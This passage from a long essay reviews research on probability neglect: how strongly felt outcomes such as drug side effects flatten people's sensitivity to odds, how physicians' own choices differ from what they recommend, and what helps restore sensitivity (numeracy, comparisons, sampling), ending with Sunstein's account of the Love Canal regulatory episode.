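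Pachur and colleagues also tested whether such methods identify the right model when it is known which model produced the choices. They simulated choices under prospect theory, minimax and four other rules, then reversed some of them at random to imitate mistakes. With 180 problems, their method identified the right model every time until they had reversed more than a third of the choices. With 40% reversed, it still identified minimax 92% of the time. But the simulated prospect theory chooser had a γ of 0.73, so the test shows that the method can distinguish minimax from ordinary weighting, which is much easier than distinguishing minimax from prospect theory with a γ of 0.1.

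Mukherjee's formula, which mixes a feeling-based value with expected value, fitted poorly when Suter and colleagues tested it, although it seems well suited to people who partly ignore the odds. Its average G² was about 49 for both kinds of outcome, and the penalty for its four parameters raises this to about 64, which is worse than the coin toss. It also didn't reduce the number of students whom no model described. As Mukherjee had predicted, the average weight on feeling was higher for side effects (0.44) than for money (0.20).

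### Prices beside the side effects

The choices of the students who saw prices directly test McGraw, Shafir and Todorov's objection that people struggle to use the odds of an outcome with no number attached. One of them might have chosen between a 15% chance of "fever (15 francs)" and a 10% chance of "diarrhoea (20 francs)".

The prices made little difference. The average γ for side effects was 0.35 with prices and 0.34 without them, and δ was 4.45 compared with 5.58, a difference that was not statistically significant. Students were about equally likely to choose the drug with the better expected value whether or not they saw prices. Even the largest effect within the 95% confidence interval is about half the gap between money and side effects, measured in log odds. The share of students in the minimax group fell from 31% to 22.5%, but with about 40 students in each condition this could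 easily be chance.

McGraw and colleagues found that putting a price on ordinary consumer goods made people as sensitive to the odds of winning them as to the odds of winning money. The lack of a price may therefore explain why people are insensitive to the odds of winning ordinary goods, but not why they are insensitive to the odds of upsetting side effects. A defender of the objection could reply that the students ignored their own prices because they had set them too low for the worst side effects.

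Suter and colleagues also compared mildly upsetting outcomes with very upsetting ones of the same type. They divided the problems by whether students rated both outcomes above or below 6 on the 10-point scale of upset, then fitted one curve to everyone's choices in each group. For money, γ was 0.42 when the losses were mildly upsetting and 0.23 when they were very upsetting. For side effects, the values were 0.29 and 0.22. The form of the information was the same within each comparison, so it cannot explain these differences.

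However, the size of the stakes might explain these results. The median loss was 200 francs in the more upsetting money problems and 15 francs in the others. People may respond less to the odds of large losses for reasons other than emotion, such as a limited budget.

### Sensitivity that falls as feeling rises

Dividing outcomes into affect-rich and affect-poor groups hides the differences within each group. Fuławka and Pachur (2022), in *An Affective Probability Weighting Function for Risky Choice with Nonmonetary Outcomes*, let the curve change gradually with each outcome's affect rating. For a side effect with a rating of a, on a scale that ends at 10, they replaced γ and δ with

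γₓ = γ^(|a|/10) and δₓ = δ|a|

A higher rating lowers sensitivity and raises elevation. The next table shows this for illustrative values of γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.5.

| Affect rating | γₓ | δₓ | Weight at 1% | Weight at 10% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 6-fold |
| 5 | 0.32 | 2.5 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 1.5-fold |
| 10 | 0.10 | 5 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 1.05-fold |

With the same two parameter values, the formula can therefore give a mild outcome a weight close to its probability and a dreadful outcome a weight that barely depends on probability. It has no more free parameters than ordinary prospect theory, so extra flexibility does not give it an advantage.

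Fuławka and Pachur compared the full formula with ordinary prospect theory and with versions in which only sensitivity or only elevation changed. They tested how well each version predicted drug choices from the 2016 and 2017 studies that had been left out of the fitting. The full formula predicted better than ordinary prospect theory in both data sets. In the 2017 data, people's weights were close to the stated probabilities for the mildest side effects, but the weighting curve was nearly flat for the worst.

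The probabilities in those studies were often unrealistic. Real drugs usually have several possible side effects, and more than 90% of side effects have a probability below 10%. Fuławka and Pachur therefore analysed another experiment, in which 92 people made 100 choices between drugs with two possible side effects each, at probabilities from 0.3% to 9.6%. The participants repeated the experiment at least two weeks later. The weighting curve was almost entirely flat over this range, whereas the average curve for money in the 2016 study rises fourfold, from 0.09 to 0.36.

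Catastrophes are usually improbable, so this experiment may be more relevant to them than the studies with chances of 50% or 90%. But it is little evidence that strong feeling made the curve flat. Sensitivity to probability fell only slightly as the ratings rose, so people also gave little weight to the odds of mild side effects. They had to compare four side effects and four probabilities at once, and the experiment included no choices about money to show whether they would have managed those better. They had also rated the side effects before choosing, which may have drawn their attention to how bad each one was. And someone who treats every chance below 10% as "unlikely" might still respond to a chance of 50%.

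Elevation rose clearly with the ratings in this experiment, but this may reflect the scale of the ratings. Fuławka and Pachur used the ratings as the values of the side effects. The gap between the worst and mildest side effects is smaller in ratings than in prices. If ratings understate this gap, larger decision weights for the worst side effects can make up for it in the fitted model. When the weighting curve is flat, a larger weight and a worse outcome have the same effect on choices.

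### What outright neglect can mean

People best described by minimax and people best described by expected value can be more similar than those labels imply. In the 2017 study, average γ for side effects was 0.21 in the minimax group and 0.46 in the expected value group. With each group's average δ, raising the chance of a side effect from 1% to 10% increases its weight by about 18% in the minimax group and 85% in the expected value group. The weight would not change under strict minimax and would increase tenfold under strict expected value. The fitting method draws individual estimates towards the group average, so the true difference between the groups is probably larger. Still, most people seem to have been somewhere between the two rules.

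The label is less informative than a measure of how much less likely a worse outcome must become before someone will risk it. When probabilities are small and δ is not too high, the decision weight is roughly proportional to p^γ. Suppose one side effect is twice as bad as another. Someone with a γ of 1 will accept the worse one once it is less than half as likely. At γ = 0.5 it must be less than a quarter as likely, at γ = 0.34 about an eighth, at γ = 0.1 about a thousandth, and at γ = 0.05 about a millionth. A doctor could advise someone with a γ of 0.05 as if she ignored probability, although strictly she does not.

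Outright neglect therefore seems best defined over a range of probabilities. A researcher can show that someone makes the same choices when a risk changes from 0.3% to 9.6%, but can't rule out that some other change in the odds would affect them. A definition limited to a range is enough for most practical purposes, provided the range covers the risks people face.

Fitted weighting curves alone can't show whether people who neglect the odds also think differently. In *Prospect Theory Reflects Selective Allocation of Attention*, Pachur, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues recorded how long people looked at each piece of information about a gamble before choosing. People with more strongly curved weighting functions, which are flatter in the middle, spent less time looking at the probabilities. This could mean that attention varies gradually between people, or that some people skip the probabilities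 more often than others.

Suter and colleagues take their results as evidence that strong feeling makes some people switch to a simpler rule. Fuławka and Pachur's formula requires no switch, because it produces neglect at the top of the affect scale. But they compared it only with other versions of prospect theory, so it is still unclear whether it would describe the people in the minimax group better than minimax does. A fair test would need more problems in which a γ of 0.1 and a γ of 0 lead to different choices.

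## Treatment decisions by patients and physicians

In the drug experiments, students imagined being patients choosing for themselves. Real patients usually choose with the help of a physician, who won't suffer the side effects and may have seen them many times. If strong feeling makes people ignore the odds, we would expect physicians to pay more attention to them than their patients do.

Any claim that physicians attend to probability more than patients do is an inference, because even the closest studies have not tested it directly. A direct test would offer both groups the same drugs, change the chance of a side effect several times, and compare how much their choices changed. In the closest studies, students imagined that they were physicians and chose between drugs at many different odds. Physicians have also said what they would choose and what they would recommend, but only with the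 odds fixed.

### One choice under two rules

Suppose two drugs treat an illness equally well, but one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a seizure and the other has a 40% chance of causing mild nausea. A patient would pay $5,000 to avoid a seizure and $50 to avoid the nausea, so the expected losses are $5 and $20. To minimise expected loss, she would choose the first drug unless its chance of causing a seizure exceeded 1 in 250. Under the minimax rule, which minimises the worst possible loss, she would choose the second drug however unlikely a seizure was.

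A physician faces this choice many times. Among 1,000 such patients on the seizure drug, about one will have a seizure, at a total cost of $5,000. Among 1,000 on the nausea drug, about 400 will feel sick, at a total cost of $20,000. Results across the physician's practice will be close to the expected value, whereas each patient either has a seizure or doesn't. Physicians therefore have a reason to consider the odds even if they are no calmer than their patients.

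But clinical experience is a poor guide to rare side effects, so physicians depend on published figures much as patients do. A physician who has given the seizure drug to 500 patients has a 61% chance of never having seen a seizure. A physician who has seen one case among those 500 would estimate the risk at 1 in 500, twice the true rate, and may remember that patient clearly.

### Choosing for someone else

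Popovic, Pachur and Gaissmaier (2019), in *The gap between medical and monetary choices under risk persists in decisions for others*, tested whether people ignore the odds less when someone else will bear the outcome. They ran two studies with 164 and 155 students in Konstanz, and about half of the students chose for themselves. In the first study, the others chose a medicine or a lottery ticket for a fellow student they didn't know well. In the second, these students imagined advising a student as a physician or a financial adviser.

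Each student made 20 choices between drugs and 20 between matched money losses, at probabilities from 5% to 100%. Students who chose for someone else guessed what that person would pay to avoid each side effect, and the researchers used these guesses as the money losses. Expected value and minimax predicted different choices in about 11 of the 20 drug problems, compared with only about five in the earlier study, so this study provided more evidence about each student's strategy.

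Popovic's (2019) doctoral thesis, *Judgments and Decisions about Risk*, reports both studies. Students reversed 40% of their choices between the drug and money problems in the first study and 44% in the second, and did so about as often when choosing for someone else as for themselves. In both studies, expected value described far fewer students when they chose between drugs than when they chose between money losses, and minimax described more.

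Choosing for someone else had a clear effect only in the second study, where students who imagined being financial advisers followed expected value less often than students choosing between money losses of their own. The gap between money and drug choices was slightly smaller when students chose for others, but only because they did worse with money by this standard. Students who imagined being physicians followed expected value no more often when choosing drugs for patients than other students did when choosing drugs for themselves.

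These results are good evidence that a gap remains when people choose for others, but weaker evidence that it is as large as when they choose for themselves. With about 80 students in each group, each study had less than a 50% chance of detecting a difference of 14 percentage points in the share who followed minimax.

Popovic concludes that feeling may not be the main cause of the gap, because students expected to be less upset by someone else's side effects but ignored the odds just as often. However, the average upset rating across the 12 side effects, on a 10-point scale, was only slightly lower for students choosing for someone else than for those choosing for themselves (6.0 versus 6.2 in the first study, and 5.9 versus 6.3 in the second). Such a small difference might not have noticeably affected choices even if feeling were the whole cause.

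A better argument for her conclusion uses the same ratings. In the first study, students who chose for themselves gave side effects an average rating of 6.2 and the matching money losses 6.0. In the study by Pachur and colleagues, side effects scored about 1.8 points higher than the money losses. If the gap arose because people found side effects more upsetting than the money losses, it should have almost disappeared in Konstanz, but it didn't.

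The wording of the question complicates this argument. Students rated how "verärgert" they would be, a German word closer to "annoyed" than to "afraid". Someone could be equally annoyed by losing €150 and by temporary memory loss, yet be much more frightened of the memory loss. The ratings may therefore not have captured fear, the feeling that matters most for probability neglect.

### Learning the odds from experience

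About half of the students in each group read the odds. The others learned them by pressing keys that showed one possible outcome at a time, a method that Lejarraga, Pachur and colleagues had used for medical choices in 2016. Learning the odds this way is closer to how a physician learns about side effects in practice.

These students drew fewer outcomes when choosing between drugs than when choosing between money losses, as if they were less interested in how often a side effect occurred. The number of draws did not depend on whether they were choosing for themselves or for someone else. In the first study, Popovic left out one student who drew about 168 outcomes per problem. With that student included, the difference between drugs and money disappears among those choosing for someone else.

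Students who learned from experience reversed fewer choices than those who read the odds (38% compared with 42% in the first study, and 40% compared with 47% in the second), though only the second difference was statistically significant. In the second study, however, expected value best described fewer of their strategies (49% compared with 61%, counting drug and money choices together). Minimax best described slightly more (37% compared with 34%), so most of the difference came from students whom neither rule described. Experience seems to have made choices less predictable without making them more sensitive to the odds.

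### What physicians choose and what they recommend

Physicians make different treatment decisions for themselves than for their patients. *Physicians Recommend Different Treatments for Patients Than They Would Choose for Themselves* (Ubel, Angott and Zikmund-Fisher, 2011) surveyed American general internists and family physicians about a hypothetical case of colon cancer or avian influenza. In both cases, one treatment offered a better chance of survival but could have unpleasant side effects. The researchers randomly assigned each physician either to imagine being the patient and choose a treatment, or to recommend a treatment to a patient.

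| Illness | Physicians | Chose the treatment with the higher death rate for themselves | Recommended it to a patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon cancer | 242 | 37.8% | 24.5% |
| Avian influenza | 698 | 62.9% | 48.5% |

The differences are about 13 and 14 percentage points, and both are statistically significant. They could mean that physicians weigh the odds more carefully for patients than for themselves. Minimax alone can't decide between the treatments, because death is the worst outcome of both. But someone who ignored the odds altogether would choose the treatment with the higher death rate, because the other treatment can cause side effects as well as death. Fewer physicians chose that treatment when recommending for a patient than when deciding for themselves.

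Physicians who weighed the odds could also choose the treatment with the higher death rate. Suppose the other treatment saves 4 more patients in every 100 but leaves 10 with a lasting complication. A physician who considers the complication more than 40% as bad as death has good reason to refuse that treatment for herself. She might still recommend it to patients if she thought most of them cared more about survival, or if she feared blame for a patient's death. Because Ubel and colleagues did not vary the odds within each case, their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

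Observers disagree about whether the recommendations were better than the physicians' own choices. A commentary in MJA InSight+ (2011) suggests that doctors considering their own treatment might do well to ask what they would recommend to a patient. Ubel told American Medical News (2011) that he expects recommendations to be more objective, and therefore better, only sometimes. In the same article, Timothy Quill, who wrote an editorial about the study, advised physicians to examine themselves for bias if they notice that their own choice differs from their recommendation. Such a difference does not necessarily reflect bias, since a physician may value the outcomes differently from the patient.

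The survey also gives reason not to use students as stand-ins for physicians. Asking students to imagine being physicians did not change how they chose drugs, but asking real physicians to make a recommendation did. In the students' problem, the drugs were equally effective and nobody could die, which was not true of the physicians' problem, but actual responsibility for patients may also matter. *Do we become more cautious for others when large amounts of money are at stake?* describes greater caution on behalf of others as a pattern in medical decisions but not in economic ones. Its two experiments found no extra caution for others even when large sums were at stake.

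### Evidence closer to the clinic

*Therapy Preferences in Melanoma Treatment* compares physicians with laypeople more directly, using a survey of melanoma patients, physicians and healthy people. The survey included questions about an intensive cancer therapy with a 1% chance of benefit. Among healthy people, 10% would accept it for themselves and 21% would recommend it, compared with 7% and 3% of physicians.

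Physicians and healthy people therefore differed much more in what they would recommend than in what they would accept. This result and the survey by Ubel and colleagues suggest that physicians' recommendations may follow the odds more closely than their own choices do. Physicians recommended the treatment with better odds of survival more often than they chose it for themselves, and they recommended the one with poor odds of benefit less often than they would accept it. But percentages as low as 3% and 7% may represent only a few physicians, and physicians know more about how hard the therapy is to endure. In another question, 67% of the physicians would not recommend the drug ipilimumab over standard chemotherapy despite its survival benefit, so they consider more than the chance of survival.

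Another comparison suggests that patients do not generally try to avoid the worst outcome. On the blog Healthcare Economist, one of the researchers behind a study of patients' and physicians' preferences writes that patients were more willing to take treatments with a larger possible benefit and a larger possible harm, while physicians mostly went by how well a treatment works for the average patient. If the patients had followed minimax, they would have avoided the larger harm. They may have weighed the odds and judged the gamble worthwhile, or hope may have led them to focus on the best outcome regardless of its likelihood.

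Surveys about hypothetical treatments also leave out ordinary reasons why people don't follow their own advice. In *The Discrepancy Between Influenza Vaccine Recommendation and Uptake Among Healthcare Workers* (2026), 22% of 390 health workers in China had a flu vaccination every year and 23% had never had one. Of those never vaccinated, 57% said they forgot, 23% thought the vaccine too expensive and 14% thought it ineffective. A gap between what health workers do and what they recommend may have little to do with how they weigh risks.

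### Is refusing the frightening drug a mistake?

The patient who refuses the seizure drug seems to lose $15 in expected value, but if she took it, she might spend a year worrying each day that she will have a seizure. If she would pay more than $15 (about 4 cents a day) to avoid that worry, the nausea drug is better for her.

The price she put on a seizure may also be too low. If the true figure is above $20,000, expected value favours the nausea drug even without the worry. A patient may find it hard to imagine losing her driving licence or being afraid to bathe her child, and she can't offer more money than she has. In Konstanz, students' prices at the start and end of the experiment correlated at 0.96 or higher, but consistent prices can still be incomplete. The difficulty of living with an outcome also matters more for real drugs than in some experiments, because a real side effect may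 be permanent, whereas Philips and colleagues told their students that one would last about a week.

Expected value is therefore an imperfect standard for an individual patient. Philips and colleagues call it a proxy for the quality of a decision and acknowledge that the person choosing may prefer the option with the lower expected value. Popovic adds that minimax can be sensible when a danger is irreversible and very harmful and people lack the time or mental capacity to weigh the odds. Sometimes nobody knows the odds for a particular patient, and the economist Manski argues that limited ability to predict how patients will respond to treatment calls for decision rules that don't depend on precise probabilities. Neither Popovic's argument nor Manski's applies to students who read the exact odds and could take their time.

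Even experts who know the same facts can want different treatments. *Oncologists vary in their willingness to undertake anti-cancer therapies* (1991) reports what university cancer specialists said they would do if they had cancer themselves. They disagreed about many forms of the disease. The researchers assume that the specialists had similar knowledge, and suggest that personal values may explain the disagreement. Surgeons and radiotherapists may also disagree about how well each treatment works. Still, if specialists disagree this much about their own care, a patient who doesn't follow her physician's advice has not necessarily misunderstood it.

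Counting dread as a reason to refuse treatment can excuse too much, though, because enough dread would justify almost any refusal. It can also hide probability neglect, since a patient who would worry just as much about a one in a million chance of a seizure is ignoring the odds. Her distress is real either way, and a physician who could reduce it by explaining the risk more clearly would help her more than one who simply accepted her refusal or called it irrational.

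The two explanations predict different choices if the wait is shorter. Suppose the seizure drug were a single injection with the same 1 in 1,000 risk, and any seizure would come within an hour. A patient who had refused the daily pill to avoid a year of worry should now accept, because she would worry for only an hour. A patient who followed minimax should still refuse, because the worst outcome is the same. A patient who thinks a seizure would be unbearable to live with would also refuse the injection, but she should accept it once the risk is small enough.

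A physician can ask a patient about such cases without running an experiment. In *Doctors choose riskier care for themselves* (2011), an Associated Press report carried by BenefitsPRO, Ubel says doctors should know what their patients value most before advising them. If a patient would take the seizure drug at one in a million but not at 1 in 1,000, the odds matter to her, and she and her physician disagree only about how small the risk has to be before she should accept it. If she would refuse at any odds, the physician still needs to find out whether she fears the wait, doubts the figures or has never considered them.

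## Numeracy, comparisons and other conditions that restore sensitivity

A patient who refuses a drug however low the odds of a side effect may not know how to interpret those odds. If she can't tell whether 1 in 1,000 is a high risk for a drug, helping her judge the figure may make her respond to it, however frightening the side effect is. If fear is the obstacle, calming her should help more. Researchers have tried both approaches.

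### Comparisons for small numbers

In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) tested whether people could judge how safe different chemical plants were when told the probability of a serious accident. People who saw a single small probability hardly distinguished risks that differed by orders of magnitude. The researchers also compared the plants with other risks, such as dying in a car accident. They concluded that people need fairly rich context to tell small probabilities apart, particularly comparison scenarios that have known probabilities and evoke people's own feelings of risk.

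A single comparison may not be enough to help someone tell small risks apart. Suppose three plants have yearly chances of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10 million of killing a given neighbour, while her yearly chance of dying in a car is 1 in 8,000. All three plants are much safer than driving, so the comparison reassures her equally about each. She also needs familiar dangers with risks between those of the plants, say one at 1 in 300,000 and another at 1 in 3 million.

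Kunreuther and colleagues explain their results with *evaluability*, a concept from Hsee and colleagues. A number has little influence on a judgment if people can't tell whether it is high or low. A shopper who reads that a sofa fabric withstands 25,000 rubs learns almost nothing until she sees another fabric that withstands 100,000.

The accident was just as dreadful with or without the comparisons, so dread alone can't explain why people failed to distinguish the risks. The comparisons seem to have helped by giving people a feeling for the numbers. People's feelings may therefore follow the odds fairly well when the odds mean something to them.

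General insensitivity to differences between small probabilities is a rival explanation for some of the evidence on vivid outcomes. Suppose people would pay 20% more to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of a gruesome death than to remove a 1 in 1 million risk. If they would pay 25% more when the same two risks are of losing a suitcase, vividness accounts for very little of their insensitivity, but if they would pay eight times as much, it accounts for most of it. A researcher can't tell which is true without the suitcase or some other affect-poor control.

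Of the experiments with tiny probabilities, Sunstein's arsenic study and its Harvard repeat come closest to having this control, because some students read a plain description of the cancer. The rival explanation is much weaker for the medicine studies, because most people know roughly what a 10% or a 60% chance is, and the same participants responded to those odds when money was at stake.

It can be hard to tell whether people neglect probability because they are afraid or because the number confuses them. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger, 2012) reports an insurance experiment with real stakes, in which a thousandfold increase in an ambiguous probability of loss had almost no effect on what people would pay for cover. Worry mattered much more to this amount than people's own estimates of the probability. But an ambiguous probability is harder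 to judge than an exact one, so people may have had little besides worry to go on. Many people also offered nothing, while others offered surprisingly large amounts. Those who offered nothing may have dismissed the loss as too remote to think about, which would make them insensitive to probability without being afraid.

### One figure or several

Heard and Rakow (2022), in *Examining Insensitivity to Probability in Evidence-Based Communication of Relative Risks*, compared lung cancer with a less upsetting outcome, a car crash. They showed 85 students at the University of Essex the same graph with two sets of labels, one for how smoking raises the risk of lung cancer and the other for how speed raises the risk of a crash. The students rated how risky and how safe each situation was, and how important it was to keep the risk down. Their ratings rose with the risk in both cases, but less steeply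 for cancer.

In a second study, 100 students and staff at King's College London saw the figures in a graph, in a table or one at a time in a sentence. Each graph or table covered two groups, such as light and heavy smokers, and the risk rose faster for one group than the other. Heard and Rakow could therefore check whether people's ratings reflected this difference, and whether people responded less to the risk of cancer.

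| Format | Ratings rose faster for the group whose risk rose faster | Weaker response to risk for cancer than for crashes |
|---|---|---|
| One figure in a sentence | no clear sign (p = 0.45) | yes (p = 0.015) |
| Table | yes (p < 0.001) | unclear (p = 0.097) |
| Graph | yes (p = 0.003) | no clear sign (p = 0.50) |

People noticed the pattern in the table as well as in the graph, so seeing several figures together probably helped more than seeing a picture, as evaluability predicts. The differences between formats in the last column could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40), since there were only about 33 people per format, and Heard and Rakow advise caution. They also cite *What shapes the probability weighting function* (Petrova, Traczyk and Garcia-Retamero, 2019) for the suggestion that visual aids can make people more sensitive to probability.

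The weaker response to cancer may not come from strong feeling either. People rated the lower risk of cancer well above the lower risk of a crash, so the cancer rating had less room to rise on the scale. They may also have relied on their existing beliefs about smoking instead of the graph. In the first study, students who thought cancer was generally worse than a crash tended to rate the cancer scenarios as riskier.

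### Skill with numbers

If people neglect probabilities partly because they don't understand them, people with more *numeracy*, or skill with numbers, should neglect them less. In *Strategy Selection in Risky Choice*, Pachur and Galesic (2013) compared the choices of more and less numerate people in large national samples from the United States and Germany. Some choices were between affect-rich options and others between matched affect-poor ones. The more numerate people were more likely to choose the option with the better expected value.

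More numerate people's general advantage doesn't show that numeracy protects them from the effect of strong feeling. Suppose less numerate people choose the better option in 65% of money problems and 50% of drug problems, while more numerate people do so in 80% and 65%. Numeracy then helps by 15 percentage points in both kinds of problem, but the affect gap between money and drug problems is the same for both groups. The medicine studies give some reason to expect this pattern, since they found large gaps among university students, who are probably more numerate than most people.

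Numerate people also differ from others in education and in how much information they gather before choosing. They may choose better because they consider a problem more thoroughly, even if they never calculate an expected value. Researchers could test whether numeracy itself improves choices by teaching some people about probability and seeing whether their drug choices then follow the odds more closely.

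### Insuring a treasured camera

In *Feeling the numbers*, Petrova, van der Pligt and Garcia-Retamero (2014) examined numeracy and fear in the same experiment. People made decisions about insuring a camera at various probabilities of loss. One group read a neutral description of an ordinary camera, and another read that the camera had sentimental value. A third group read the sentimental description and then thought about how they could cope with losing the camera and what good might come of it.

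People who read only the sentimental description overweighted small chances of loss more than those with the ordinary camera, and their fear statistically accounted for the difference. The difference disappeared among people who had thought about coping. Their decisions reflected hope as well as fear and came closer to what standard theory recommends, especially among the more numerate. The more numerate people's feelings also varied more with the size of the risk. Numeracy seems to have made people's feelings more sensitive to probability, much as the comparisons between chemical plants did.

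The coping exercise is better evidence about fear than a comparison between drugs and money, because it kept the sentimental camera and the odds the same. But it may have changed more than fear. Someone who remembers that she has copies of all her photographs has less to lose, so she should pay less for insurance even if she was never afraid. As with the kiss experiment, finding that people gave small chances more weight isn't enough to show a flatter curve.

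A less frightening name may sometimes be enough to restore sensitivity to probability. Heard and Rakow describe research by Sinaceur, Heath and Cole on decisions about eating beef. People considered probability when they read about "Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease", but went by their emotional reactions when they read about "mad cow disease".

### "20%" or "20 out of 100"

Doctors often express risks as frequencies, such as "10 in 100 patients", to make them easier to understand, but frequencies can also make a risk more frightening. In *Violence risk assessment and risk communication* (Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor, 2000), a psychiatric patient seemed much more dangerous when the chance that he would become violent was "2 out of 10" than when it was "20%". The researchers attribute this to the more frightening images that frequencies evoke. A reader can picture two violent men more easily than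 a 20% chance. In a follow-up study, *Communicating Violence Risk*, clinicians were also more likely to keep a patient in hospital if they read "20 out of 100 patients" than if they read "20% likely".

These results show that frequencies can make a risk seem larger, but not that they make people less sensitive to changes in its probability. If "2 out of 10" seems twice as dangerous as "20%", and "1 out of 10" seems twice as dangerous as "10%", then doubling the probability increases the perceived danger by the same proportion in either format.

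Lejarraga, Pachur and colleagues (2015), in *Decisions from Experience*, found no such effect for medicines. Thirty students in Basel read the chances of side effects as percentages and another 30 read them as frequencies. The format made no difference to how often they chose the drug with the better expected value. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the violence studies, because the clinicians in those studies judged one patient at a time, while the students chose between two drugs with risks shown in the same format. If frequencies made both drugs more frightening by the same amount, the students would have had no reason to change their choice. A picture of 100 people with 2 coloured in might therefore help a patient compare two drugs but frighten her away from a drug she was considering on its own.

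### Learning the odds by sampling

Lejarraga and colleagues also had a third group of 30 students, who learned the odds by sampling outcomes, as some of Popovic's students later did. If people neglect probabilities because a written figure means little to them, seeing how often a side effect occurs should reduce the neglect. All 90 students made nine choices between drugs and nine between matched money losses.

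The researchers estimated γ for the sampling group twice, using the true odds and then the frequencies that each student had actually seen.

| How students learned the odds | Better expected value: money, side effects | γ: money, side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 79%, 64% | 0.89, 0.20 |
| Sampling, judged by the true odds | 70%, 56% | 0.79, 0.31 |
| Sampling, judged by the odds they saw | not given | 0.81, 0.53 |

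The affect gap remained when students sampled the odds instead of reading them. In both conditions, they chose the option with the better expected value about 15 percentage points less often for drugs than for money. Minimax correctly predicted 65% of drug choices after sampling and 70% after reading.

The estimates of γ are slightly more encouraging. A student whose draws suggest that a 25% risk is 50% can respond only to the 50%, so judging her by the true odds may understate her sensitivity. When the estimate uses the odds students saw in their draws, the fitted weight of a side effect rises by 38% as its chance goes from 20% to 80%, compared with 11% for students who read the odds. For money, the weight more than triples in both cases. But each student made only nine drug choices, so the improvement is uncertain, and even if it is real, most of the gap between side effects and money remains.

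As in Popovic's studies, students drew fewer outcomes for drugs than for money, averaging 16.7 per problem compared with 22.1. Of the 30 students, 25 drew fewer for drugs. They may have cared less about the odds, or found it unpleasant to keep looking.

Sampling would be a poor way to learn about catastrophes, just as clinical experience is a poor guide to rare side effects. If a side effect has a 1% chance, someone who draws eight outcomes has a 92% chance of never seeing it and may then treat it as impossible. In earlier experiments with money, people who learned by sampling tended to give rare events too little weight. Lejarraga and colleagues could not test this properly for side effects because they used very few rare ones.

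### Making the cost of caution visible

Sunstein predicts that people will attend more to probability when the costs of neglecting it are "on screen". He cites an unpublished study by Matthew Harrington, which found that frequent travellers would give up less money and waiting time to reduce a small risk of an air disaster. This is somewhat surprising, because they face the risk more often, but they also face the queues more often and so may be more aware of the burden of extra security. However, people who are less afraid of flying probably fly more, which could produce the same result. To test Sunstein's prediction, researchers would have to vary how visible the costs are and see whether people then respond more to changes in the odds.

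Making the downside of avoiding a risk visible doesn't always seem to help. Lejarraga and colleagues describe a study by Waters and colleagues, who asked people about a drug that would cut their risk of colon cancer from 23% to 4% but raise their risk of stomach cancer from 2% to 6%. Adding the two risks gives about 25% without the drug and 10% with it, so refusing the drug is clearly much riskier. Participants still seemed to ignore the probabilities. The drug prevents 19 colon cancers for every 4 stomach cancers it causes, so someone who had considered the odds might still refuse it, but only if she thought causing herself a cancer was almost five times as bad as failing to prevent one.

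## Love Canal, Alar and arsenic in drinking water

People who ask a government to protect them from a danger seldom see what the protection costs. If Sunstein is right that people consider probability more when they can see the costs, probability neglect should be especially strong in politics. He thinks it helps explain why American governments have spent large sums on low-probability environmental hazards, such as the buried waste at Love Canal and the apple chemical Alar. Zeckhauser and Sunstein use the same two cases to argue that public pressure leads governments to neglect probabilities.

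Sunstein argues that a hazard with a dreadful worst case, such as a child's cancer, arouses strong emotion. People who feel this emotion think about the worst case and hardly at all about its likelihood, so low estimates of the risk don't calm them. They demand protection, and elected officials provide it. The resulting law, in his view, costs far more than such a small risk justifies.

The experiments bear mainly on the second step, and most people in them responded weakly to the odds rather than ignoring them. Participants usually read one exact probability and chose for themselves. In a public controversy, people may have no figure or several conflicting ones, and a law results from many people's decisions. Sunstein's theory predicts expensive laws against small risks, but so do several other theories. He concedes that he can't rigorously demonstrate his explanation, because many mechanisms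 influence regulation.

### Buried waste at Love Canal

Between 1942 and 1953, the Hooker Chemical Company dumped more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste in Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York. The company covered the waste with earth and sold the land to the local school board for $1. The site became a school and a playground, and a new neighbourhood of more than 200 houses grew up around it.

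The alarm over Love Canal began after the canal overflowed in 1976, according to *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999). Officials identified the site as a major source of an insecticide found in Lake Ontario fish, and local newspapers reported burnt children, foul smells and black sludge. Tests then found low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed these results in early 1978 and said that the levels were not threatening, but residents heard much more frightening claims over the next two years.

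| Date | What residents heard | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| August 1978 | The state health commissioner called the site a "great and imminent peril" | The state agreed to move 239 families |
| Early 1979 | New studies reported very high rates of miscarriage, nervous breakdown and urinary disease | Congress heard the findings |
| May 1980 | A leaked study reported chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents | President Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more families |

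Later in 1980, Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up abandoned waste sites across the country. The EPA had been working on such a law before Love Canal became national news, but Kuran and Sunstein consider the publicity crucial to its passage. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion.

Scientists later discredited the studies of 1979 and 1980. In 1982 the EPA analysed 6,000 samples of soil, air and groundwater from the evacuated area and elsewhere, and reported no evidence of environmental contamination at Love Canal. The Department of Health and Human Services found the area as habitable as the comparison areas. Kuran and Sunstein add that follow-up studies by the state health department found no abnormal health trends among residents. They conclude that nobody has proved the site ever posed a significant risk.

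That conclusion is weaker than it sounds. For the follow-up studies, Kuran and Sunstein rely on a report by the American Council on Science and Health whose title calls its cases "unfounded health scares". They were writing in 1999, when a child born beside the canal in 1975 was 24, and cancers can take decades to appear. Even a complete follow-up could miss a risk worth worrying about. If the waste gave cancer to 1 in 1,000 of some 3,000 evacuated people, it would cause three cases, too few to detect among the hundreds of cancers that 3,000 people develop anyway. Yet Sunstein notes that the US Supreme Court has suggested a risk of 1 in 1,000 might well be significant enough to regulate.

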